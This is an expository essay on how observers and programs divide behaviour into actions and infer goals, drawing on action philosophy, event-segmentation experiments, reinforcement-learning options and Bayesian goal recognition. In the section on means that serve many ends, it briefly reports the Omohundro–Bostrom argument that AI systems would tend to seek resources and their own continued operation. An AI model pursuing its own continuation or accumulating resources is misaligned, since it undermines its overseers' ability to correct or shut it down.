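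Goldman counts the shooting and the killing as two acts, so the shooting can end on Monday without the killing ending then. But this doesn't settle when the killing ends. If it ends when the victim dies, the gunman completes an act the day after his own death. If it ends on Monday, the killing is again over while the victim is still alive.

Another view, which later writers attribute to Thomson, includes the result in the act, so that the killing begins with the shot and lasts until the death. This fits the ordinary belief that nobody has been killed until they are dead, but it makes the killing continue through most of Tuesday and all of Tuesday night, when there is no killer. Bennett described a duellist who drops dead just as his own bullet hits his opponent, and thought it plainly wrong to say that the duellist did anything to his opponent later that day. When the terms of a dead man's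 will surprise his wife, all he did was sign the will while he was alive, so such cases don't show that the dead do things.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the gunman fired on Monday, that the victim died on Wednesday and that the shot caused the death. An observer trying to infer the gunman's goal doesn't need to settle the rest. She needs to identify the behaviour that his plan could still guide, which ended on Tuesday at the latest. Whether it ended on Monday depends on what he did after the shot. If he sat beside the wounded man for hours with a telephone in his pocket and didn't call a doctor, that is also behaviour, and it may be better evidence of his goal than the shot.

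### Whether there is a smallest action

If we never do more than move our bodies, an observer might hope to start with the smallest bodily movements and build up to larger actions. Philosophers call an action *basic* if the agent doesn't do it by doing something else. Arthur Danto argued that there must be such actions, because if every action required doing another one first, a person could never begin.

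In 2008, Michael Thompson argued that in one important sense there are no smallest intentional actions. Suppose someone intentionally pushes a stone along a path. To get it to the end, he has to push it to the halfway point, and he seems to do that intentionally too. The same is true of pushing it a quarter of the way, an eighth of the way, and so on. However short a push the observer picks, the agent carried it out by making a shorter one. The argument also works without distances, because an observer can divide almost any action into stretches of time.

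It follows that anyone who performs one intentional action performs infinitely many. According to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, Thompson accepted this and thought it looks absurd only to people who assume that an agent must think of each intentional act in advance. Nobody could think of infinitely many pushes beforehand, but an agent wouldn't need to if an act can be intentional simply because it is part of something the agent is intentionally doing.

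The regress that worried Danto does little to weaken this argument. Pushing the stone halfway is the first part of pushing it all the way, and a person who has begun any of these pushes has begun all of them. The regress would defeat the argument if each shorter push were a separate action that had to be completed before the longer one could start.

Defenders of basic actions have a better reply, which appeals to the agent's know-how. Jennifer Hornsby has argued that an agent who knows what she is doing must know how to do the things by which she does it, and that this regress must end in something she simply knows how to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a baseball pitcher. She may be unable to make the movements of a pitch except by throwing a ball, so pitching can be basic with respect to her know-how. It isn't basic in the sense that Thompson attacked, because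 moving her hand is still a means by which she pitches.

His opponents can also question whether every segment is intentional in its own right. The woodcutter swings his axe in one practised movement and doesn't aim at the first inch of it, though that inch is no accident. If an intentional action has to be something the agent aims at, the swing may divide into smaller intentional actions only up to a point, and that point may come fairly soon. Much of the disagreement is about how much "intentional" requires.

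Douglas Lavin has argued for Thompson's side. A basic action takes time, so it must have earlier and later parts. If the agent doesn't do those parts intentionally, they merely happen, and Lavin thinks this would leave people alienated from their own actions, somewhat as Marx thought workers were alienated from their labour. This seems overstated for the first inch of a swing, which few woodcutters would consider a separate achievement, but philosophers still disagree about it.

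If Thompson is right, behaviour has no smallest intentional units for an observer to find, but she loses little in practice. A faster camera would only give her more segments, most of which, like the woodcutter's minutes between 9.14 and 9.20, would match nothing the agent planned.

### Actions that someone interrupts

A woman steps off the kerb, and a bus knocks her down in the middle of the road. She was crossing the street, even though she never crossed it. Linguists and philosophers call this the *imperfective paradox*, after the grammatical form used for things still in progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who is buttering toast in his bathroom when a scream makes him drop it in the toilet before he finishes. The paradox arises because actions like crossing a street involve reaching an end, such as the other side, and something can prevent that.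 It doesn't arise with verbs like "walk", because if the woman was walking when the bus hit her, then she had walked, however briefly.

So "she was crossing the street" describes what she did in terms of an end she didn't reach. Grammar alone doesn't show that this end was her goal, since a leaf can also be blowing across the street and never reach the other side. But if someone had asked the woman why she was stepping off the kerb, she could have answered that she was crossing the street, and that would have been true even though she was about to fail.

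Thompson pointed out that people naturally explain actions in this unfinished form. The man at the pump moves the lever because he is pumping water, and pumps water because he is poisoning the household. In the finished form, the explanation becomes "I have moved the lever because I have poisoned them", which sounds as if he had already poisoned them and moved the lever for that reason. The larger action explains the smaller one while the larger one is still incomplete. Schutz's account of the project has the same consequence, because the finished act that the agent imagines can guide his behaviour even if he never completes it.

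Several philosophers, including Hornsby and Helen Steward, have concluded that actions are processes rather than completed events. A process of buttering toast can speed up, stop for a while and continue in the kitchen, whereas a completed event has a fixed length and place. *Events, processes, and the time of a killing (2020)* applies this to the gunman. According to the paper, the puzzle about dates arises because people look for an event that corresponds to the killing when they should be thinking about processes. This removes the need to find a single completed event, but Tuesday night still needs explaining, when the gunman is dead and the only relevant process is going on in the victim's body.

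A woman with a definite goal walks a few yards into the road and is hit by a bus. An observer who recorded only completed acts would note just that she walked those few yards. A woman with a different goal, such as fetching her hat from the middle of the road, could have done the same. If the bus had missed her, the next few seconds would probably have shown what her goal was.

### Two men at the same pump

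If one neighbour reports that the man is pumping and another that he is poisoning the household, both may be right. The word "by" helps show how the results of his action depend on one another. He poisons the household by filling the cistern, so cutting the pipe would prevent the poisoning. He also scares the squirrel by pumping, even though scaring it is not part of his plans.

Anscombe considered another man at the pump, who also knows that the water will poison the household. Asked why he is poisoning them, he says that he doesn't care about that and is only doing his job. She held that if he is telling the truth, he doesn't intend the poisoning, because this isn't the kind of answer that makes an action intentional. In the terms used here, the deaths are a side effect for this man, who only wants his wages, but they would be a final or intermediate end for someone who wanted the household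 dead.

Davidson would count one action for each man. Goldman would count several for each, and could find the same connections between pumping, filling and poisoning in both cases. Knowing that each man is pumping and also poisoning the household doesn't help either, because the question is whether he is pumping *because* he is poisoning them. University of Notre Dame lecture notes criticize Thompson for never explaining what makes such a "because" true, beyond the fact that the person is doing both things. They question whether it is enough to add that he wouldn't be doing the one if he weren't doing the other.

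Anscombe asked whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. The man at the pump who says he was only doing his job has an obvious motive for saying so. An observer on the path doesn't have even his account. She only sees him move his arm up and down until the cistern is full, then walk home.

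## How people and programs divide observed behaviour into units

People watching the same film generally agree on where one action ends and the next begins, so they don't divide behaviour at random, although Schutz complained that their divisions are arbitrary. The American psychologist Darren Newtson began testing this in 1973 by showing people a film of someone doing something and asking them to press a button whenever they judged that one meaningful action had ended and a different one had begun. Newtson (1977) reviewed those experiments and added others in *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance*, a report for the US Army on how well observers can judge other people's performance.

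He told viewers that there was no right or wrong way to divide the behaviour into units. In one set of instructions, he gave the example of someone who turns, walks over to a door, pushes it closed, turns and walks back. A viewer could mark each of those movements separately or mark the whole sequence as one action, closing the door.

In 1963, Dickman showed people a film, gave them a stack of cards describing it in tiny steps, and asked them to group the cards into "happenings". They agreed closely about some dividing points and very little about others. Newtson reports that most of the disagreement came from people choosing larger or smaller units within the same hierarchy of goals and subgoals. So two viewers can divide the film at different points and still have the same idea of what the person is doing.

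### How well viewers agree

To test whether the boundaries were stable, Newtson had 57 people watch eight short silent films, including one of a woman setting a table, one of a woman dancing, and one of a man clearing a table by knocking the plates onto the floor. Five weeks later the same people watched the films and pressed the button again. Newtson divided each film into two-second intervals and compared the number of presses in each interval on the two occasions. The average correlation was a little over 0.6, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. Hardly anyone could remember for five weeks where they had pressed, so they must have been responding to something in the films. Boundaries in the table-setting film were among the most stable, while those in the dance film were among the least stable when viewers could choose whatever units seemed natural.

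People also had their own pace. Those who pressed often during one film tended to press often during the others.

Newtson tested whether people divide behaviour into units without being asked to. He took nine 30-second films in which 20 people had already marked boundaries, and cut out between a sixth and a half of a second at moments that many of them had marked and at moments that few had. He then asked 21 new viewers, who had not divided the films, to say where some action was missing. They noticed far more of the cuts at the popular boundaries. Longer cuts were easier to notice than shorter ones at these boundaries, but not in the middle of a unit. This suggests that people do divide behaviour without being asked, although cuts at boundaries may also be easier to notice because more changes on the screen at those moments, so that a cut leaves a bigger jump.

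Later researchers usually measure agreement between viewers with a score. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* describes how to calculate it. Researchers divide a film into one-second bins, work out what proportion of viewers pressed a button to mark a boundary in each bin, and correlate each viewer's presses with those proportions. A viewer scores well by pressing where other people press, whether or not those points match what the person in the film was trying to do.

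Viewers can agree very closely on boundaries when the cue is obvious. In *The limited reach of surprise*, 18 people marked films made up of distinct scenes. At least 11 of them marked each scene change, while no more than four marked any other moment. But each scene change moved the story to a new location, so the viewers mostly agreed on divisions the film-makers had created. Boundaries that many people mark also seem to feel important. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, a separate group rated the strength of various boundaries and gave higher ratings to those that more viewers had marked.

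### Small units inside large ones

The woodcutter has plans within plans, so a good observer should find smaller units inside larger ones. When he puts the last log in the shed, he finishes with that log and with the shed at the same moment. In *What's Happening?*, Zacks and Tversky (1997) looked for this pattern. They filmed actors making a bed, doing the dishes, assembling a saxophone and fertilising houseplants. Then they had 32 Stanford students mark each film twice, once into the smallest units that seemed natural and meaningful and once into the largest.

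The coarse boundaries fell on fine ones more often than chance would predict. With each film divided into one-second bins, the two kinds coincided 2.50 times per student per film, against 1.92 expected by chance. The difference was clearer in the timing, as a coarse boundary was on average about 2.5 seconds from the nearest fine one, compared with 5.3 seconds by chance. In a later experiment, *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events* found the same nesting, which became stronger when viewers described the activity as they watched.

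Instructions strongly affect how many units viewers mark. The paper *IBES* compared coarse and fine marking on two films. Viewers divided one film into an average of 4.6 coarse or 12.0 fine segments, and the other into 6.1 coarse or 18.1 fine segments. A claim that a film contains twelve actions therefore needs to include what the viewers were asked to mark.

Nesting doesn't prove that viewers had grasped the person's goals. Zacks and Tversky pointed out that a hierarchy could arise without any influence from goals or from scripts, the standard sequences people expect in familiar situations. However, they found that coarse and fine boundaries lined up better for the familiar activities (beds and dishes) than for the unfamiliar ones (saxophones and houseplants). The difference was statistically significant when measured by timing (p = 0.04), but not quite when they counted matches in bins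 (p = 0.059). Previous knowledge therefore probably helps viewers align the two levels, but this evidence is weak.

### What makes viewers move the boundaries

In one of Newtson's 1973 experiments, viewers watched a man assembling a model of a molecule. Some of them saw a version in which the man did something unexpected for 30 seconds, and after that they divided his behaviour into smaller units. Newtson thought they were looking for more information because they no longer understood the man.

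People seem to divide behaviour into larger units when they know its goal. Newtson cites a 1956 study by Lyons in which people described two attempts at solving a problem. They used small units when the attempt looked like random trial and error and larger ones when every step led towards an obvious goal. Lyons had people talk into a tape recorder, which Newtson considered a poor way to measure units, but the result is plausible, since someone who sees that a man is building a bookcase doesn't need to think about each screw.

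Kurby and Zacks (2008) explain how people divide activity into events with *event segmentation theory*, which holds that people constantly predict what will happen next. When the activity changes, their predictions briefly get worse, they update their understanding of the situation, and they experience this as the start of a new event. If so, a boundary depends on what the viewer expected as well as on what the agent did. Someone who has chopped wood all his life expects a woodcutter to stop and sharpen his axe, but a tourist may think the woodcutter has started a new job.

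How finely viewers divide behaviour also depends on their own interests. Newtson offered some viewers money if the man in a film finished building a tower in time. Those who stood to win two dollars marked about 12 actions, while those with 25 cents or nothing at stake marked between 20 and 23. He suspected that the larger prize had lowered the count by exciting viewers, but he found only weak evidence of a similar drop when he tried to excite viewers with bursts of noise. In *Communication Set and the Perception of Ongoing Behavior*, people who expected to tell somebody else about what they saw also marked fewer actions than other viewers.

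The size of the units viewers mark can affect how they judge the person they are watching. In one of his 1973 experiments, Newtson told some viewers to mark the smallest units and others the largest. Both groups saw the same behaviour, but those marking the smallest units became more confident about what the man was like and more inclined to explain his behaviour by his character.

Even with the same instructions, these viewers may not all be marking the same kind of thing. Yates, Sherman and Yousif (2023) complain that psychologists have no settled definition of an event. They argue that if walking through a doorway can create a boundary, it is hard to say what an event is not. This is a practical problem for someone trying to infer goals, because a person who walks from the kitchen to the hall to fetch a broom crosses such a boundary partway through the task of sweeping the floor.

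### Babies who notice a badly placed pause

Dare Baldwin and colleagues (2001) asked whether infants divide behaviour into actions before they can talk. They showed infants of 10 and 11 months a video of an adult doing ordinary tasks without stopping, such as picking up a towel and hanging it on a rack. The infants then saw versions that paused briefly. They looked longer when the pause came partway through an action than when it came as the adult completed one, as if the interruption had surprised them.

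A baby could find a pause halfway through an action odd without understanding what the adult intended. People doing household tasks generally look at an object, pick it up, put it down and then turn to something else, and the baby may have learned only this sequence. *Babies Catch a Break* describes a possible way to learn it. Eight-month-olds can pick out word-like units in an artificial language by tracking which syllables tend to follow one another, and the study found that infants of seven to nine months track similar regularities in what they see.

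*Individuation of Actions from Continuous Motion* reports that infants could count a puppet's different actions, such as a jump, a fall and another jump, if the puppet stood still briefly between them, but not if it moved continuously. This makes a simple explanation in terms of movement harder to dismiss. It doesn't contradict Baldwin's result, because a puppet jumping and falling has no obvious goal.

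### The agent's own level of description

The agent doesn't always use the same units either. The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner started from Anscombe's point that a person can describe the same behaviour in many ways, and asked which description he has in mind while he acts. In their *action identification theory*, people think of what they are doing at the highest level they can manage. They think about its purpose and larger effects when the work goes easily, and focus on the details when it gets difficult.

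Suppose a woodcutter is splitting dry, straight logs and thinks of himself as stocking the shed or getting ready for winter. Then he reaches a log full of knots, and for ten minutes he is trying to get the blade in beside a knot without jarring his wrist. His reasons for splitting wood have not changed, but an observer who asks what he is doing during those ten minutes will get a different answer and may think his goal has changed.

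People absorbed in details may also accept someone else's description of the larger action. *The Emergence of Action* (Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues, 1984) reports two experiments on this. It concerns people who find themselves doing something they hadn't set out to do, adopt the new description, and go on to act in line with it. The man who tells a passer-by that he is filling his shed, and then does fill it, would be an example.

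How broadly observers describe an action depends partly on how they see the agent. In *What Do I Think You're Doing?*, people who credited someone with more thought and intention also described that person's actions more by their effects and less by their physical details. They did the same for someone they liked. A friendly neighbour may therefore report that the woodcutter is keeping his family warm, while a hostile one reports that he is hacking at logs. The study doesn't establish whether people first credit the agent with thought and intention or first describe the action broadly.

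### Units with a start, a rule and a stop

Researchers who build learning programs need units for a different reason. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible, and it learns slowly if it has to decide every tiny movement separately. In 1999 the computer scientist Richard Sutton and colleagues proposed longer units called *options*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an option as a triple:

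o = (I, π, β)

I is the set of states in which the option can start, π is the policy the agent follows while the option is running, and β(s) is the probability that the option stops in state s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a house with three rooms. Cleaning a room is one option, which starts at the door to that room and stops at the door to the next.

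The woodcutter's option might start whenever he has an axe in his hand and a whole log on the block. Its policy is to swing at the log. The probability of stopping is 1 once the log has split and, say, 0.1 after each swing that fails to split it, since he sometimes gives up. If the log never split, he would stop after ten swings on average.

None of an option's three parts is a goal. The option specifies where the behaviour stops, but the agent could stop because it has succeeded or given up. The definition also doesn't specify how long a unit should be. A single movement counts as a one-step option, and a whole winter's woodcutting could be an option too.

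In practice, the programmer often decides where the units end. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, mentions the simplifying assumptions that options stop after a fixed number of steps and can start anywhere. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) groups states into blocks, like rooms in a house, and ends an option as soon as the agent leaves its block. These choices work well for making a program learn faster, but an observer who used them would divide the woodcutter's morning into ten-minute pieces, or by whether he was in the yard or the shed.

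### Programs that find units in a record

Other programs try to find the units in a record of behaviour, usually so that robots or software can reuse them. Researchers in this area call the units *skills*. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) describes two common approaches. A program can group similar stretches of behaviour, or it can look for moments when the behaviour changes.

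*Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) uses a very simple version of the second approach. The program turns each step in a recording of computer use into 15 numbers. Ten give the type of action, such as a click or a keystroke, and the others give its position on the screen, its time, the length of any text and the amount of scrolling. The program marks a boundary between two consecutive steps if the distance between their sets of numbers is above a threshold.

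Under the paper's coding of steps, changing from a click to typing adds a distance of √2, the same as moving a click from one corner of the screen to the opposite corner. Clicking on a search box and typing a word therefore involves a large jump, though most people would call it one action. The paper acknowledges that its rule can split a single skill in this way, and suggests replacing it with one based on errors in predicting the next action.

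*Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses a method based on event segmentation theory. A trained model predicts what the agent will do next from its observations so far, and the program looks for boundaries where the predictions are wrong. This should avoid splitting a search into separate actions, since typing is easy to predict after a click on a search box. But the boundaries depend on what the model has learned, just as a human viewer's depend on what the viewer knows.

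CompILE, a 2019 program that divides behaviour into segments, requires users to specify in advance how many segments there are and roughly how long each one lasts. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) criticises this requirement and presents a method that looks for units at several levels, as people do. The method uses observed states, without a record of the agent's actions or rewards.

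An older approach chooses the units that give the shortest description of the recorded behaviour. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) applied this to options, and *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) used it to merge short pieces of behaviour into longer ones that recur. In the 2024 method, the programmers limit how many skills the program may use and choose how much weight to give brevity, so they still influence the size of the units.

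A program can also divide the record where the agent's immediate goal, or subgoal, seems to change. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that does this. It divided recordings of a person moving through a simulated set of four rooms, inferred a reward function for each segment, then learned where the corresponding options should start and stop. Another program learned and planned better with those options. That is good evidence that the units were useful, but it doesn't show that the person had been thinking in them.

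### One morning, divided three ways

Shortest description and change of subgoal both sound reasonable, and they can disagree about a very short record. Let H stand for hitting a log, C for carrying the pieces to the shed, and S for stacking them. The woodcutter's first log splits at one blow, the second needs two and the third needs three:

H C S H H C S H H H C S

The shortest description is the one with the smallest total of letters in its unit definitions and items in the resulting record. A single step needs no definition, so listing the morning step by step gives a total of 12. Making HCS a unit adds a three-letter definition but shortens the record to six items, for a total of 9. Every other choice of units gives a longer description, provided each unit is a fixed string of steps.

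Dividing the record by subgoal puts a boundary after the last blow to each log, because the man wants the log split while he is hitting it and wants the pieces in the shed afterwards. The definitions of HH, HHH and CS have a combined length of 7, and the record then has six items. The total is 13, which is longer than the record with no units.

A program that uses prediction errors may find yet another division. If it sees only the letters, it can learn that S always follows C, and that H always follows S unless the record ends. But after H, the next step is H half the time and C half the time, so its predictions often fail there.

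| Criterion | Units |
|---|---|
| Shortest description | HCS, H, HCS, H, H, HCS |
| Change of subgoal | H, CS, HH, CS, HHH, CS |
| Unpredictable next step | H, CSH, H, CSH, H, H, CS |

The shortest description groups the blow that splits a log with the stacking rather than with the earlier blows to the same log. Prediction from the letters alone groups the stacking of one log with the first blow to the next. Neither grouping is likely to match how the woodcutter thinks about his morning.

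The subgoal division looks more natural only because we already assumed that he wanted each log split and then stored. If we had assumed a single goal, such as getting the wood into the shed, there would be no change of subgoal between the blows and the carrying.

A richer vocabulary also changes the shortest description. Suppose the program can detect when a log splits and can define units with a stopping rule, as options do. It can then treat everything done to one log, "hit until the log splits, carry, stack", as a single action. If the stopping rule counts as one more item, the definition has four items and the record has three, so the total falls to 7. That seems a sensible way to divide the morning, but the program reached it because somebody gave it a better vocabulary, not because the woodcutter did anything differently.

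### When agreement is evidence about the plan

Newtson thought his results showed that the units viewers pick out depend partly, but not entirely, on what they see. That seems right. But Schutz objected to units that ignore what the agent means by his behaviour, and viewers can agree on units that ignore it.

Newtson attributes to the psychologists Roger Barker and Herbert Wright the argument that the units people perceive in behaviour must have some basis in the behaviour itself. They reasoned in 1955 that people generally interpret one another's behaviour correctly and respond to it sensibly. Someone who couldn't tell when a colleague had finished speaking, or when the person ahead had finished paying, would often get into trouble. Barker and Wright also thought that this ability covers only a middle range, since people don't normally perceive muscle twitches or lifelong undertakings as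 units. People's success with queues and conversations is therefore little evidence that they would recognise a plan that lasts all winter.

The button experiments could test the argument more directly, since a researcher can know the agent's plan. Zacks and Tversky's actors followed scripts with twelve steps, but the reported results compare each student's coarse boundaries with the same student's fine ones and don't show how often the students identified the twelve steps. Even a good match would apply mainly to actors who had been given clear steps to perform, and most people wash up without such instructions.

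When viewers agree on where the boundaries fall, they have picked up the same cues and have similar expectations. Their boundaries match the agent's own units when those cues coincide with the steps of his plan. A woman setting a table puts down one plate before she fetches the next, so viewers can easily see the steps of her plan. When the woodcutter agrees at ten o'clock to sell his logs and carries on chopping, viewers have no cue to the change in his plan, and they could all agree that nothing had ended.

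Conjurors rely on people dividing behaviour in the same wrong way. A conjuror appears to put a coin in his left hand, then reaches into his pocket with his right hand for a wand. The audience thinks he has finished with the coin and started on something else. In fact the coin is still in his right hand, and he reaches for the wand to get rid of it, so for him both movements are part of one action. The trick works better the more firmly the audience agrees on the boundary between them.

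## Telling a final end from a step towards it

A conjuror's audience mistakes one action for two. Observers outside magic shows make the same mistake when they try to work out someone's goal. They also commonly misplace the boundaries of an action in two other ways.

An observer who stops watching too early may mistake an intermediate end for the final one. If a neighbour sees a man digging a hole and goes indoors before he plants an apple tree in it, she may think he just wanted a hole. Watching for too long can lead to the opposite mistake. A woman gives a dinner party, and by midnight her kitchen is full of dirty plates. An observer who assumes that the last thing recorded is the goal will wrongly conclude that she gave the party to dirty the plates. By the same reasoning, a log that rolled downhill and broke a fence had the goal of breaking it.

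Suppose an observer watches a woman measure her bedroom window, borrow a ladder and drive to a shop. If he takes these as three unrelated errands, each with its own goal, he makes the same mistake as the conjuror's audience. He may be right about the goal of each errand and still not know that she is putting up a blind.

The neighbour could misread the man's goal however long she watches. The longer she stays at the fence, the less likely she is to think he wanted a hole, but the more side effects she will see that she could mistake for his goal.

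### A man withdraws some cash

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a piece of behaviour should change an observer's mind. Suppose a man withdraws cash from a bank. The observer thinks he either wants to keep it at home, with a probability of 0.7, or wants to pay a debt, with a probability of 0.3. These are her *prior* probabilities, the ones she starts with. She also needs the probability that he would make the withdrawal under each goal. Suppose it is 0.8 in both cases. Then:

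P(debt | withdrawal) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.3

She has learned nothing about which goal he has, because only the ratio between the two probabilities matters, and here it is 1. The result would be the same if both were 0.1 or both were 0.99.

The man then takes the road to his creditor's house. He would very probably do this if he meant to pay the debt (0.9), and would rarely do it if he meant to keep the cash (0.05). Now the ratio is 18 to 1:

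P(debt | withdrawal and road) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89

If the observer had gone home after the withdrawal, she would still have thought he was probably keeping the money.

The figure of 0.89 depends on which goals she considered. Suppose there is a bicycle shop on the same road, and she should have given a probability of 0.1 to his buying a bicycle, leaving 0.6 for keeping the cash. If a man buying a bicycle would also take that road with a probability of 0.9, the probability of the debt is 0.27 / (0.03 + 0.27 + 0.09), or about 0.69. She can't tell from Bayes' rule that she has left out the bicycle.

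### Means that serve many ends

The observer learned nothing from the withdrawal because cash has so many uses. AI researchers often call intermediate ends *instrumental goals*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) cites the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on these goals. Both argued that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation.

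The same is true of people. Almost anyone with a plan can use money, information or access to places. Someone who copies the office key and finds out who will be in the building on Friday evening may be planning a burglary or a surprise party. When a means is equally useful for every goal the observer is considering, seeing the agent acquire it doesn't change the probabilities she assigns to those goals. More observations of the same kind don't help, so after fifty withdrawals the probability of the debt would still be 0.3.

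Such behaviour may still show that the man has some plan that needs money. The details can also reveal more than the general description. If he owes £437 and withdraws exactly £437, the observer might give that amount a probability of 0.8 if he is paying the debt and 0.01 if he isn't. The probability that he is paying the debt then rises from 0.3 to about 0.97 before he has left the bank.

Observers also tend to see more of the means than of the end, because means often come earlier and take longer. A couple may save for fifteen years and buy a house in one afternoon. Anyone who observes them at a random moment will almost certainly find them saving, and may conclude that they want money for its own sake.

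### How long two goals can look alike

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures how long an agent can hide its goal while still taking a shortest route to it. The observer sees every step and knows which goals are possible. A sequence of steps from the start is *non-distinctive* if it could begin a shortest route to at least two different goals. The *worst-case distinctiveness* is the length of the longest such sequence. The higher it is, the longer the observer may have to wait to identify the goal.

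Their example is a passenger in an airport walking to one of two gates. The floor is a grid, and the passenger starts at the bottom in the middle. The domestic gate is four squares up and two to the left, and the international gate is four up and two to the right. Passengers can't move diagonally, so each gate is six steps away. A step to the left can't be part of a shortest route to the international gate, nor a step to the right part of one to the domestic gate, so her first sideways step reveals her goal. But she can walk straight up for four steps before she has to turn, and until then she could be going to either gate, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

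A single barrier can reduce it to 0. If the airport blocks the first step upwards, the passenger has to start by going left or right, which reveals her gate, and she still needs only six steps. Keren and colleagues looked for such changes in four kinds of standard test problem, allowing only those that didn't lengthen the shortest route to any goal. With their better search method, they found changes that make agents reveal their goals sooner in 47% of the problems of one kind but only 9% of another.

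They also proved that worst-case distinctiveness can never exceed the length of the shortest route to the second most distant goal, because two routes can share at most the whole of the shorter one. This limit matters when one possible goal lies on the way to another. Suppose the bank is on the man's shortest route to his creditor. Until he reaches the bank, everything he does fits both a man who only wants to go to the bank and a man who wants to go on to the creditor. The observer can't tell which he is until he either stops or continues.

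This observer assumes that people take the shortest route, so a passenger who wanders left to look at a bookshop before going to the international gate would mislead it. Keren, in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, extended the measure to agents that depart from the best route, on purpose or naively. *Goal recognition design with nonobservable actions* covers records with missing steps, and proposes choosing where to put sensors so that the observer can recognise the goal sooner.

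### What people infer from part of a path

People can often guess where someone is going before he gets there, even if he doesn't take the shortest route. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared people's guesses with the inferences of several mathematical models. Each model uses Bayes' rule to infer an agent's goal from its steps, on the assumption that the agent usually, but not always, chooses efficient ones. A parameter called β sets how consistently the agent chooses the better step. If one step's value is one unit higher than another's, an agent with β = 2 prefers it by about 7 to 1, while one with β = 0.5 prefers it by less than 2 to 1.

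The models differ in the kinds of goal they allow. In the simplest, the agent has one fixed goal. In another, it can change its goal along the way. In a third, it can have a subgoal, a place it wants to visit before the final one. Baker and colleagues also tested a rule of thumb in which the inferred goal is whichever object the agent has just moved towards, regardless of its earlier path.

In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move around a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall, and others had a wall with a gap. If the alien walked round the wall when the gap offered a shorter way to B, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest steps led equally towards both. They were taking into account a route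 it could have chosen but didn't. The rule of thumb did not account for this, because it used only the latest step.

Another 16 people saw each path up to its last pause and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal from one or more starting points. They then judged whether, from a new starting point, it would go straight there or pass through a particular place on the way. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

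| What viewers judged | One goal | Changing goals | Possible subgoal | Latest step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal when the animation paused | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Path from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The changing-goals model matched people's answers best in the first two experiments. In the first, its lead over the rule of thumb was small and came mainly from a few mazes. In the second, the models with one goal or a subgoal did badly because their predictions stayed the same at every point on a path, while people's answers changed along it. In the third experiment, the subgoal model was clearly best. The changing-goals model and the rule of thumb weren't designed to predict new paths, and Baker and colleagues had to extend them to get even 0.54.

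The models with changing goals and those with subgoals explain a bend in a path differently. Suppose a man walks towards the market, then turns and goes home. The market may have been a final end that he abandoned when he changed his mind, or an intermediate end where he wanted to stop on his way home. One walk can fit both explanations, but if he sets off from the doctor's surgery the next day and again goes home by way of the market, a change of mind becomes much less likely.

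Viewers relied on this in the third experiment. They were more confident that the alien had a subgoal when the detour was longer, and when the alien passed through the same place from several starting points. An observer could explain any path perfectly by adding enough subgoals, including one for each stumble. But if she gives complicated goals a lower prior probability, then by Bayes' rule an extra subgoal makes an explanation more probable only if it explains enough of the path to outweigh the lower prior.

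These correlations measure how well the models match people's judgements, not how often those judgements are right. The researchers drew the aliens' paths themselves, so the aliens had no real goals to check viewers' answers against. In the first two experiments they also marked the possible goals with letters, while someone watching a person in the street has to think of the possible goals herself.

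### Short recordings of long plans

A program can learn from far more behaviour than any person could watch, but most of that behaviour is recorded in short pieces. Steinhardt and Evans discuss this problem in an essay on *inverse reinforcement learning*, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Internet services record many people for a short time each. To see a long plan unfold, an observer would need a continuous record of one person over several years, and such records are much rarer.

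Short records of many people make it hard to tell different plans from different stages of the same plan. If one student is reading and another is sitting an exam, they may want different things, or one may be further along in the same plan. Steinhardt and Evans compare this with opinion polls that question new people each time. If a candidate's support rises by two points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away from her.

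Even a long record can show mostly intermediate ends and leave out what they led to. A website may record a student reading course notes nearly every day but not record her passing the exam or getting an internship because of it. If the program assumes that the record is complete, it may infer that she reads course notes for their own sake.

Complete records don't entirely solve the problem, because a program can predict behaviour well while being wrong about its purpose. In their example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A program that assumes he enjoys boring tasks will predict his behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A program that recognises his goal but is wrong about what the plan requires on two days will be correct on only 98. Anyone who chose between the programs by their accuracy would pick the one that was wrong about his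 goal.

One objection is that the details of how someone works would favour the correct explanation. Someone who studies for an exam goes back over the topics he finds hard, whereas someone who enjoys reading notes may not. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but point out that although linguistic theory describes sentences as branching trees, the language models that best predicted the next word represented sentences as strings of words, without the trees. This is only an analogy, and the details may well be enough in a particular case, but it shows that an explanation closer to the real structure won't necessarily predict better.

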